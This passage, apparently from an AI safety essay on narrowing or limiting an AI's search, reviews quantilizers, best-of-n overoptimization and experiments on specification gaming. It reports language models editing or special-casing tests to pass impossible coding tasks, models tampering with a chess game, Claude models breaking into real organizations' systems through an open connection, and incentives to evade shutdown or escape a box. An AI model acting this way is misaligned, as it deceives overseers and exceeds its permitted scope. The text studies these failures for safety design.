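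Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates without changing the set of options. If true values vary around zero with variance $\tau^2$ and errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate of an option's value is its score multiplied by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. This removes the disappointment. But if $\sigma^2$ is the same for every option, all the scores shrink by the same factor and the same option wins. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others and so shrink more. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that, in a simplified model, a suitable penalty for uncertainty gives better results than choosing the highest score. Penalizing uncertainty could be a gentler alternative to deleting strange options, if the designers can tell which scores to distrust.

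### When large errors are rare and when they are not

Assuming normally distributed errors is optimistic because very large ones hardly ever occur. The table compares them with exponential errors, which have a mean of 1, and power-law errors, which exceed any value $x \ge 1$ with probability $1/x^2$. The columns use different scales, so values are comparable only within a column.

| Options searched | Expected largest error, normal | Expected largest error, exponential | Expected largest error, power law |
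|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56.1 |

Cutting 1,000 options to 100 lowers the expected largest error by less than a quarter if errors are normal and by more than two thirds if they follow the power law. Narrowing therefore helps much more when huge errors are more likely. For many of the cases in between, Zhang and colleagues give a formula in which the expected largest error among $N$ options grows as $(\ln N)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for normal errors, 1 for exponential errors and smaller still for errors that are more prone to extremes.

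A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Otherwise, it has a light tail. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out how this difference affects the true value of high-scoring options. An option can reach an extreme score because either its true value $V$ or its error $X$ is extreme. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that a system picks at random among all options that score above a threshold $t$.

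If the error has a heavy tail and the true value $V$ has a sufficiently lighter one, nearly every option that scores above a very high threshold $t$ does so because of its error. As $t$ rises, the average true value of these options falls to that of an option picked without regard to score. If the error's tail is thin enough and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true value instead rises without bound. Kwa and colleagues call the first outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

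The theorem shows less harm than the name suggests. On average, the selected options are neither better nor worse than a random one, so if random options are mostly harmless, the search is mostly wasted effort. A search favours harmful options only if the errors are related to the harm.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when true value has an upper limit, the effect of examining more options depends on how the errors in their scores are distributed. With independent normal errors, the choice keeps improving towards the best possible value. With Laplace errors, which are roughly exponential in both directions, it improves up to a plateau. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average, as in Kwa and colleagues' result. But if the errors are normal and their spread is greatest for low-value options, the choice can end up worse than a random one, because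 those options produce the most extreme scores.

For questions with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the trouble begins. Let both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores. Suppose that right answers score higher by $g$ on average, but that wrong answers vary more, with a standard deviation that is larger by $s$. The best wrong answer then catches up with the best right one at about

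$$n^\star = e^{g^2/(2s^2)}$$

answers. Say that right answers score 1 point higher on average. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 answers. If they differ by 0.5, it comes at about 7. A limit of 100 answers would be comfortable in the first case and far too generous in the second, and designers would need a good estimate of a small difference to know which case they were in.

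A version of this relation is plausible for planners too. People have checked the score mainly against familiar plans, so it should be least reliable for strange ones. If strange plans are also more often harmful, the most extreme scores will tend to go to harmful plans. Narrowing the search would then help even if the errors were normally distributed.

### Effort limits in practice: best-of-n selection

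In *best-of-n*, the simplest way to search with a language model, the model writes $n$ answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The number $n$ is purely an effort limit, because it controls how many answers the system examines and leaves every answer the model could write in the option space.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this limit rises. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they let one "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained other reward models to imitate it. As $n$ grew, the imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and could then fall. The results fitted a simple curve,

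$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The quantity under the root is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the answers the system returns with those the model normally writes.

The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Suppose this happens at $n = 100$, where $d$ is about 1.9. At $n = 1{,}000$, $d$ is about 2.4 and the system keeps 92% of the peak gain, while at $n = 10$ it gets only 86%. On this curve, searching ten times too much loses less of the gain than searching ten times too little, so a tight effort limit can sacrifice some of the gain. This does not make overshooting safe, because an average over ordinary answers is weak evidence about a rare disaster.

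In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the amount of human preference data to the law, because a reward model trained on more comparisons makes smaller errors. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and imitations with 0.6 to 4 billion, and their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The right limit on search effort is therefore not constant, because better data can justify a longer search.

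Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models and found scores that looked mostly normal. An automated search for high-scoring strings raised one model's score only from an average of 0.33 to 2.24, although it could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. This made Gao and colleagues' findings puzzling, because if errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, more search should not have made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that whatever produces a large error also tends to make an answer bad.

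Gui and colleagues' results on real answers fit that explanation. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was correct at least as often as answers in general. The six exceptions were all in programming. One reward model did best with $n = 2$ and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by $n = 32$. Three others reduced correctness from the start. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs with Starling-7B gave correct code 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random. Starling-7B is from the same family as one of the models that had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues.

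Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to set a limit on $n$ wherever the top scores looked suspect, and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 answers, the limits raised correctness by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations but made almost no difference elsewhere, so the average gain over all 65 was only 0.85 points. The researchers needed to know which answers were correct to find the bad combinations, and the spread of the scores alone was a poor guide.

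These failures were faulty programs rather than dangerous plans, and 32 is a tiny number of options. A flaw that affects only the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 answers comes up in about 0.3% of searches with $n = 32$ and 63% of searches with $n = 10{,}000$. These figures come from the same counting formula, which Gui and colleagues use to show that flaws in the very top-scoring answers go unseen until $n$ is large. Good behaviour in a small search is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in a large one.

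Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the fixed limit with a selection rule that is pessimistic about uncertain scores. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, they prove that best-of-n can perform as well as any method under strong assumptions and with the right $n$, but performs poorly when $n$ is too large. They also prove that their own rule's results do not get worse as $n$ grows. If such rules work for planners, designers could keep a wide search and restrict only the final choice.

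### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, designed an effort limit that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) describes it. Designers start with a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. A *q-quantilizer* ranks actions by score and picks at random, in proportion to $\gamma$, from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it matches the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it approaches a maximizer.

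Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does and the score leaves out. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most the base distribution's expected harm divided by $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

Concentrating all the probability in a fraction $q$ of the distribution makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the expected harm is also at most $1/q$ times as large.

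Suppose the base distribution consists of 10,000 equally likely plans, one of which does 1,000 units of harm while the rest do none. Imitating the base distribution does 0.1 units of harm on average. In the worst case, the harmful plan has the highest score. A 0.1-quantilizer then picks it one time in 1,000, for an expected harm of 1 unit. A 0.01-quantilizer picks it one time in 100, for 10 units, and a maximizer picks it every time, for 1,000 units. Moving from imitation to $q = 0.1$ could add 0.9 units of expected harm, so it is worth doing only if it improves the visible result by more than that.

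Best-of-$n$ has a similar guarantee. Selecting the best of $n$ independent answers multiplies the probability of any answer by at most $n$, so the expected harm is at most $n$ times that of a single answer. Best-of-100 therefore has the same worst-case bound as a 0.01-quantilizer. However, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected score of all methods that raise no action's probability by more than a factor of $1/q$.

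The guarantee also applies to a problem with the cauldron robot, which could meet its threshold by building a second robot that maximizes the score. People rarely fill cauldrons that way, and if the base distribution reflects this, a quantilizer will rarely do it either, whatever score the plan gets.

It matters that the cap applies to every action separately. Developers often train chatbots under a limit on KL divergence, which is an average, and Kwa and colleagues proved that such a limit can fail when scores have heavy tails. Suppose that a model's outputs exceed any score $t \ge 1$ with probability $1/t^3$. Training could shift the model so that one output in 100,000 scores above a million. That would raise the average score by at least 10 without necessarily improving true value, yet the KL divergence would be only about 0.0003, compared with 0.19 for even best-of-two. The shift would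 make those extreme outputs ten trillion times more likely than before, whereas a 0.01-quantilizer could make them at most 100 times more likely.

The quantilizer's bound rests on assumptions that designers would have to check, and *when to use quantilization* gives two of them. The effects that the score leaves out must all be losses, and these losses must be small on average under the base distribution. Hidden gains can mask losses in that average. Suppose that one rare plan has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another does 1,000 units of hidden harm. They cancel out in the base distribution, so it looks harmless, but a quantilizer may keep the second plan and drop the first. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. If hidden losses have a known and tolerable maximum, designers may as well maximize.

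A quantilizer's safety depends heavily on the choice of base distribution. If people regularly take a harmful action, a quantilizer based on their behavior may take it up to $1/q$ times as often. This includes actions whose harm people do not recognize and so have no reason to avoid. A base distribution made up of a machine's own suggestions is only as safe as those suggestions.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues applied the idea to a setting in which the observed reward is false in some situations. Their agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) visits every situation once, then stays in one picked at random from those with high observed rewards. It does nearly as well as possible if false rewards are rare and many situations are truly good. But the method limits only the agent's final choice. The agent still has to visit the bad situations to observe their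 rewards, so the method would not prevent harm caused by a single visit.

MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason may be that the increases in risk multiply. If a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, a 0.1-quantilizer can make each choice 10 times more likely and the whole sequence 1,000 times more likely. With ten choices, the factor is ten billion. To keep the original guarantee, a system would have to quantilize over whole plans instead of single steps, and its designers would need a base distribution over those plans.

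## Experiments that widen or narrow the options

Nobody can list the dangerous options that would score highest in a real system, but experimenters can change what a system is able to do and count how often it picks an *exploit*, an option that scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Most of the exploits in these experiments do no damage, so the counts are better evidence of how often the score diverges from the goal than of how much harm would follow.

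### Finer control in a traffic simulation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour so that it earns more reward. They used four simulations: road traffic, a city's COVID rules, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. In each simulation, they trained agents on a flawed score and evaluated them with a second score that represented the true goal.

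The researchers tested an action limit directly in the traffic simulation, where the agent sets the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step of 1, a car could accelerate by 1 or 2 units but not by 1.5. As the steps became finer, the flawed score stayed roughly constant while the true score fell. Coarse controls therefore protected the true goal with almost no loss in the flawed score, and anyone who watched only that score would have missed the difference. The test covered one simulation and one network size, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

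The study's most striking exploit depended on the size of the network instead. Each network controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The true goal was to shorten the average journey, but the score measured average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway went faster while the passengers in the stopped car stayed stuck. Stopping was also an option for the small networks, since braking takes no special skill, but only the larger ones settled on it.

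The COVID agent had only three possible actions each day: tighten the rules, relax them or leave them alone. Over 200 days that still allows about $3^{200}$, or $10^{95}$, sequences of choices, so an action limit that looks strict at each step can leave a huge number of possible plans. Larger networks learned to tighten the rules before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and restrictions low, but the score left out political cost, which the researchers counted as part of the true goal.

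Five of the nine flawed scores led to a lower true score, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden as networks grew. Some of these failures are debatable. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which the researchers counted as a loss for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. In Riverraid, larger networks generally did better on both scores, although some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

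### Coding tasks that only cheating can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave language models programming tasks with no honest solution. They took 103 short problems from one existing benchmark and 349 repairs to real software from another, and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where a correct program returns 2. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was flawed. The intended option is therefore to fail the tests, and a model can pass them only by cheating.

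GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76% of the software repairs when one test had a wrong expected value, but on only 2.9% of the short problems. This gap seems to support narrowing, because a repair involves many files and a set of tools, while a short problem asks for a single function and the model had no tools. But a single function evidently still left plenty of room to cheat, which weakens that evidence. On a second version of the short problems, in which two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, so its cheating depended heavily on how the instructions were worded.

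The wording of the instructions mattered much less for the repairs. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of repairs with contradictory tests under looser instructions and 54% under strict ones. Narrower tasks may make an instruction easier to enforce, but the two sets of tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

Zhong and colleagues also varied access to the tests, the number of attempts and the ways a model could end a task. The figures in the table all come from software repairs. The percentages are for the version with contradictory tests, except honest passes, which come from the original tasks.

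| Change | What it varied | Cheating | Honest performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests read-only instead of writable | Actions | Lower, especially for models that mostly edit tests | About the same |
| Tests hidden | Information and actions | Near zero | Lower |
| One submission instead of several | Effort | 38% to 33%, average of all models | 83% to 80% |
| Added a way to abort and call a person | One extra option | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12% | Slightly lower |

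In the read-only condition, the researchers restored the original tests before scoring, so editing them didn't improve a model's score. How much this helped depended on how each model cheated. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods more than 14% of the time, so editing made up less than 58% of their cheating. The other methods work through the program itself, for instance by recognizing a test and treating it as a special case. Read-only access is a blocklist with one entry, so a model that would have edited the tests can still use the other methods.

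Hiding the tests worked much better. The models could still write any program, but they no longer knew which one would satisfy a wrong test. The restriction is therefore closer to a domain limit than to an action limit, and the result agrees with the earlier point that cutting off a whole family of options does more than cutting single ones. Most of the few programs that still passed seemed to do so because they were written to handle unexpected tests in general. But honest programmers also use tests to find out what the software should do, and the models solved fewer ordinary tasks without them. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding tests or making them read-only wherever practical.

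Limiting models to a single submission had a small effect on both honest passes and cheating. Letting them see which tests had failed and try again raised honest passes by 3 percentage points and cheating by 5. The cheating figure comes from tasks that nobody can pass honestly, so the two figures can't be used to estimate how much cheating would accompany each extra honest pass in ordinary work, where a model has less reason to cheat.

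The abort option fits the premise poorly, because adding it enlarged the option space and yet cheating fell. A model that only maximized passed tests would never abort, since an abandoned task does not pass. GPT-5 and o3 evidently do not behave this way, and having an acceptable way out changed what they did. The option had far less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Part of the fall in cheating may have come from fewer attempts, because aborting ended the run immediately.

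Models also cheated more when they had more tools. For the repairs, Zhong and colleagues compared a simple setup, in which the model typed commands to the computer, with one that added a text editor and other tools. Honest performance rose along with cheating. But a model that can type commands can already edit any file, so the extra tools made few, if any, new exploits possible. The researchers suspect that developers had mostly trained these models in setups with tools, which made them more inclined to cheat there. If so, this comparison is better evidence about the models' habits than about the effect of having more options.

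A narrower setting did make cheating easier to catch. Two Claude models that reviewed the transcripts for Zhong and colleagues flagged 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on software repairs, where a model could present a violation as a legitimate choice, such as keeping compatibility with older software. Narrowing also gives people and monitors less to search through, a separate benefit that the count of dangerous winners doesn't include.

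### When the exploit is in plain view

Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research (2025) asked language models to beat a strong chess program. They gave the models access to the computer running the game instead of an interface for legal moves, so the models could act outside the rules of chess. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tampered with the game rather than outplaying their opponent.

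An interface that accepted only legal moves would have removed that exploit. It would have reduced honest performance only slightly, because the models had little chance of winning by fair play. The study is still weak evidence about how often models cheat in general. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes it as a single toy setting and introduces a broader set of eight settings.

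Two of the settings give the model very few options. In one, the model answers a multiple-choice question after learning that a particular wrong answer will earn the most points. In the other, it chooses between a good action with a low reward and a bad action with a high reward. The multiple-choice setting had one of the three highest average rates of exploitation, along with easy programming problems and a sales task in which a model could meet its quota by recording invalid sales.

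Cutting the options to a handful therefore does nothing if a bad one remains and the system has information showing that it scores well. But these settings give the model the exploit, so they measure whether the model will use an exploit rather than whether it can find one. The argument for narrowing is mostly about finding unforeseen options, and the designers of these two settings put the bad option there themselves.

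The same study varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro were allowed 2,480 tokens at low effort and 16,000 at high effort. All six models exploited the tasks more often at high effort, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting where more reasoning led to less exploitation, and the two Claude models exploited the tasks at or near their highest rates with no reasoning at all. Limiting reasoning thus leaves a model less room to work out an exploit, but also less room to notice that the exploit is wrong.

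Training had a larger effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the rate of exploitation rose by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on programming tasks and 43% on other tasks. Training is also a search for high scores, and much of it used programming problems. Restricting what a finished model can do would not remove any tendency that this search had already produced.

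### Large searches with narrow outputs

AlphaEvolve is a better test of whether a search finds options that people did not foresee. Its search is narrow in the sense that the mathematical objects it returns have no direct effect on the world, but the spaces it searches are large and irregular enough to contain objects that experts have missed.

AlphaEvolve found loopholes even though it had no tools for tampering with anything, because it could exploit a flawed evaluator with an ordinary mathematical object in the right place. Georgiev and colleagues mention evaluators that tested conditions only at separate points, and setups that consulted cheap language models, whose unreliable answers the search could also exploit. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applied AlphaEvolve to a problem in geometry, reports apparently perfect scores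 that came from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring.

Georgiev and colleagues used one restriction to exclude options their evaluator could not judge. They wanted arrangements of points and lines in which as many points as possible lie on lines. A computer that rounds its numbers can't distinguish a point on a line from a point extremely close to it, so a search could be credited for near misses. The researchers therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept are fractions, for which the check is exact. AlphaEvolve soon found one of the main known constructions, a rectangular grid of points. But some arrangements cannot be built from whole-number points, so the search could never find them, however good they were.

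They handled a related problem through the score. In a search for sets of points that contain no convex polygon of a given size, they gave a score of minus infinity to any set with two points too close together or three points almost in a line. This rule also discards some good sets. In both cases, the restriction worked because the designers knew where their evaluator was unreliable and kept the search away from there, whereas excluding the same number of options elsewhere would have left the loophole open.

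Designers can also leave the search wide and check the winner more strictly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* uses this approach in its 2026 search for faster matrix multiplication. Each candidate program ran for about five hours with rounded numbers, and a separate program then recomputed the final result with exact fractions. Mathematicians can work this way because a bad winner wastes only computing time. A planner's designers could also check a plan before anyone carries it out, but they would need a test as reliable as exact arithmetic, and most plans have no such test.

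In one case, narrowing the search to what people expected would also have excluded a useful result. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew the exact limits of an inequality about polynomials and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm them. Its results indicated that the true limits were slightly different, and the researchers realized that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. Another mathematician later proved the corrected inequalities.

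*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives mathematicians the job of designing evaluators "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". Most of the work of preventing exploits in these projects went into designing the score, and the narrow output mainly kept the consequences of a failure small.

### Proofs that a program checks

In formal proof search, the score can be nearly perfect. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a program can check every step. Georgiev and colleagues used it when they wanted complete certainty about one of AlphaEvolve's constructions. But requiring proofs in Lean excluded a lot in 2025. An AI system called AlphaProof produced a Lean proof for a three-dimensional construction, but the four-dimensional proof was too hard for it, so people had to check that case by hand.

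AI systems soon got past that limit. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the company wrote out its results in full in Lean.

Suppose that a proof runs to ten million lines. Someone reading a line a second without a break would need almost four months to get through it, and the number of possible texts of that length is far beyond any search. By the counting argument, such a space ought to be full of bad winners. It is safe in one important respect because of the score. Let $U = 1$ if the checker accepts a text as a proof of the theorem, and $V = 1$ if the text really proves it. If the checker is sound and the theorem is stated correctly, then

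$$U = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; V = 1,$$

so no false proof can win, whether the search examines ten texts or $10^{100}$. Premise 2 recommends a smaller option space, but here the designers can leave the space enormous. (A valid proof can still have harmful uses, as when it reveals how to break a cipher.)

Only the two conditions are left for people to foresee. A theorem can be stated wrongly in ways that are easy to miss, because formal languages have conventions that ordinary mathematics lacks. In Lean, for example, dividing by zero gives 0, so a statement may be true for a reason unrelated to what its author meant. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, someone who had posted a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, admitted that they had misunderstood how Lean handles restrictions of this sort. Their list of changes to the rebuilt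 proof included removing all axioms and placeholders, which let an author assume a step without proving it. A checker can correctly verify everything in a file even when the file proves much less than its title suggests.

It helps if people settle the statement in advance. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, along with the theory it depends on, to Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean. Anyone can compare the conclusion of a claimed proof with that public statement. Reading the statement and its definitions takes far less work than reading ten million lines, and the work doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

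A strong search might find a flaw in the checker, as it might find any other loophole. Using several independent checkers reduces this risk, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. An AI that writes proofs on a computer it controls could also alter the theorem or the checker, just as the coding models altered their tests. Formal proof is therefore a narrow output only if somebody runs the final check elsewhere, on a statement the AI could not change.

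### How many exploits, and how bad

These studies all measured how often systems chose an exploit, not how many exploits the option space contained, and that rate changed for reasons unrelated to the size of the space. New instructions cut GPT-5's exploit rate from 92% to 1% with the same programs available, and an extra option reduced its cheating by more than four fifths. The restrictions that clearly worked removed either the information needed to find an exploit or the reward for using it. The experiments therefore support using targeted restrictions to make exploits less frequent, but give little evidence that a smaller option space does so by itself.

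These experiments provide less evidence about severity, because in every case the damage stayed inside a simulation, a test or a piece of mathematics. An old example shows that severity may have little to do with the number of options. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to design software for stopping aircraft on a carrier, a case retold in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). The software controlled only the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. Almost immediately the search produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. It had found that an enormous force would break the simulation, which then recorded the force as zero, according to Zhong and colleagues.

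The simulated carrier landing had a very simple action space, yet the winning option could have wrecked a plane on a real carrier. A coding model with free use of a test computer has far more options, but the worst it did in these experiments was pass a test dishonestly. The possible harm depends on what the output can affect. A program that can only submit a set of points to an evaluator may contain many exploits, but the worst of them would waste a few hours of a mathematician's time.

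## Not running a search, and running it in the hope that it fails

In the coding experiments, hiding the tests worked better than making them read-only, because hiding them left the models little to search for. Arbital discusses much more capable systems and draws a similar contrast between an AI that does not look for a harmful plan and one that looks for a harmful plan while its designers hope it finds none.

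### Direction, limitation and opposition

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to keep an AI from doing harm. *Direction* means the AI wants the right thing in a domain. *Limitation* means it does not think or act there. *Opposition* means it would act wrongly if it could, and people try to stop it from succeeding.

Suppose that an AI suddenly gains Internet access. A well-directed AI does good with it. A limited AI does nothing with it, because its programmers have not yet added the Internet to the domains it may think about. With an AI that would misuse the Internet, engineers have to rely on opposition, such as keeping its computers off the network and putting the processors in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the AI makes its memory circuits transmit to a phone mast.

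Let $I$ be the set of plans in the option space $\Pi_M$ that use the Internet. A limited AI searches only $\Pi_M \setminus I$, the plans that don't use it. Direction leaves $I$ in the search and relies on the score to rank its harmful plans low. Opposition also leaves $I$ in the search, and relies on the designers' barriers to make every harmful plan in it fail. The designers therefore face the same problem as before, because the barriers must stop even the plans they never thought of. A good barrier can even steer the search towards plans that get round it, because the plans it would stop score badly.

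Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* gives the design rule that people should never build an AI that comes into conflict with them by design. Running a program that searches for a way out of its box is a mistake even if the search fails, because the programmers chose to run it and could never be confident that they had blocked every exit. Arbital lists phone signals and persuading an operator as possible exits, but notes that neither would be the unexpected one, because people have already thought of both.

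Barriers are still useful as a fallback. Nuclear power plants have concrete containment shells in case the core melts down, but nobody would run a reactor they expected to melt down just because it had a shell. Developers should likewise keep an unfinished AI off the Internet, and if it tries to get online, they should find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

A shutdown button shows why limitation is attractive. A directed AI has to want the button to exist, want it to reflect what the operators decide, have no wish to influence that decision, and want only an orderly shutdown once the button is pressed. Meeting one of these conditions tends to break another. An AI that only wants the button to exist still wants nobody to press it. If programmers make it want the button pressed whenever the operators want it pressed, it has a reason to change what the operators want.

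A limited AI never plans around the shutdown button, so it needs none of these wishes, but it is hard to build. A capable AI that searches for any way to fetch coffee will also search for ways to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The limit therefore has to cover the smaller searches that a permitted search starts, and Arbital calls this a major open problem.

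### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (last updated in April 2016), asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome directly. If it would then cause a catastrophe, the design has a bug, however unlikely the scenario. He compares this to rocket software that would crash and blow up the engines if four planets lined up. NASA would fix the fault even if the next such alignment were a century away, because the crash would show that the program handled some more general case wrongly.

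A narrow AI seems certain to fail this test. If it is safe only because it cannot order equipment or knows no pharmacology, it stops being safe when the test gives it that ability or knowledge.

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI itself stick to an allowlist, which keeps excluding strange new options however suddenly they appear. He similarly proposes that the AI detect its own new abilities and pause until somebody approves them. This does not depend on the programmers' reaction time, whereas having them watch for a sudden jump in ability and press a pause button works only if they are faster than the jump.

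Arbital advises designers to assume that the AI "just will get Internet access on some random Tuesday". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that something close to this happened that year. In its prompts for security exercises, Anthropic told Claude models that they had no Internet access and set no limits on where they could look. A configuration error had left the connection open, and some of the models broke into real organizations' systems.

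A stated limit might have helped, but a model may not keep to it. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to about 30% of the time. In a separate replication, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Still, an allowlist written in the instructions is clearly weaker than the kind Yudkowsky has in mind, which is part of how the AI chooses.

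### Which limits pass the test

Limiting the AI to a list of permitted actions gives partial protection. It stops the AI from taking new kinds of action, but a permitted action can become dangerous if its effects change. For example, the AI may still send the engineer a message after somebody connects the engineer's inbox to a program that carries out orders. To avoid this danger, the AI would also have to notice that an old action had gained a new effect, and pause.

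Domain limits have more trouble with the part of the test that supposes the AI is omniscient. If an AI stays out of pharmacology because it knows none, omniscience would remove the limit. If the limit instead governs what the planner may consult, the AI could know all of pharmacology and still plan without it. This requires designers to be able to separate what an AI knows from what its planner uses, which is a large assumption about how an AI's knowledge is organized.

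Limits on effort, such as a cap of 100 options or an hour of computing, do worst. They work only because extreme options are hard to find, and an omniscient AI would know the highest-scoring option without searching. A rule that accepts any adequate plan is no better, since an omnipotent AI could choose from countless outcomes that qualify, including terrible ones.

Quantilizers are a partial exception. If an action is so new that the base distribution gives it zero probability, a quantilizer never takes it, however high it scores. The base distribution works like a weighted allowlist, so it has the same problem as an allowlist when old actions gain new effects.

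### How large a jump to plan for

Paul Christiano doubted that designers needed to plan for such extremes. In a comment on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, he asked whether a system with many parts should stay safe if one part became omniscient and the others did not. He thought this would be a nice property but an ambitious one. He did not expect huge differences in power to arise unnoticed by the AI systems that design new ones, so the value of planning for them depended on how likely they were. He was also not persuaded that a design which fails at some large enough difference is suspect at smaller ones, because designers can say fairly precisely how much difference it tolerates.

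A reply on the page argued that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, then limit that part or shut down. This seems a reasonable precaution if jumps are rare. Gradual progress makes it harder to apply, because somebody has to decide how large a gain should trigger a pause. If an AI pauses only when its ability rises by 10% in one step, 25 steps of 9% would make it more than eight times as capable without a pause. Comparing each new level with the last approved one would avoid this, if somebody can measure ability that well.

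Christiano may now think sudden change is more likely. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* reported that he gives only a 40% chance that the rise of advanced AI will be slow by his own definition, though this is second-hand. The open Internet connection shows that an AI can gain options suddenly without becoming more intelligent. Anthropic traced the earliest break-in to January 2026, and neither the company nor its testing partner noticed the connection until July. The case does not refute Christiano, whose doubt was about unnoticed gaps in power between AI systems, but it does support planning for sudden access.

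### Asking before searching more widely

Under the minimality principle, a planner needs permission to search across domains. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* has similar rules for an AI that paints cars pink. The AI should ask before developing new technology or taking control of new resources, and it could flag any step unlike the plans people have already approved.

The search leaves out plans that combine subjects until somebody agrees to include them, which also lets in any such plans that nobody foresaw. The programmers therefore have to decide whether to allow the wider search before they know what it will find, and then judge the result. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* counts the user's ability to confirm that a plan is acceptable as part of the unsolved problem.

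A comment on the Arbital list describes how such a check can fail. Researchers trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot held the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, although it was far away. The researchers fixed this by adding data on the positions of the robot's joints. A person reviewing a plan could be fooled in the same way if the plan's description left out something important.

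Another commenter preferred to have people reject plans with huge side effects and let the AI learn from the rejections what to avoid, so that designers wouldn't have to write the limits by hand. The worry in reply was that nobody might be able to test whether the learning had worked before failure became disastrous.

### Keeping a search inside one domain

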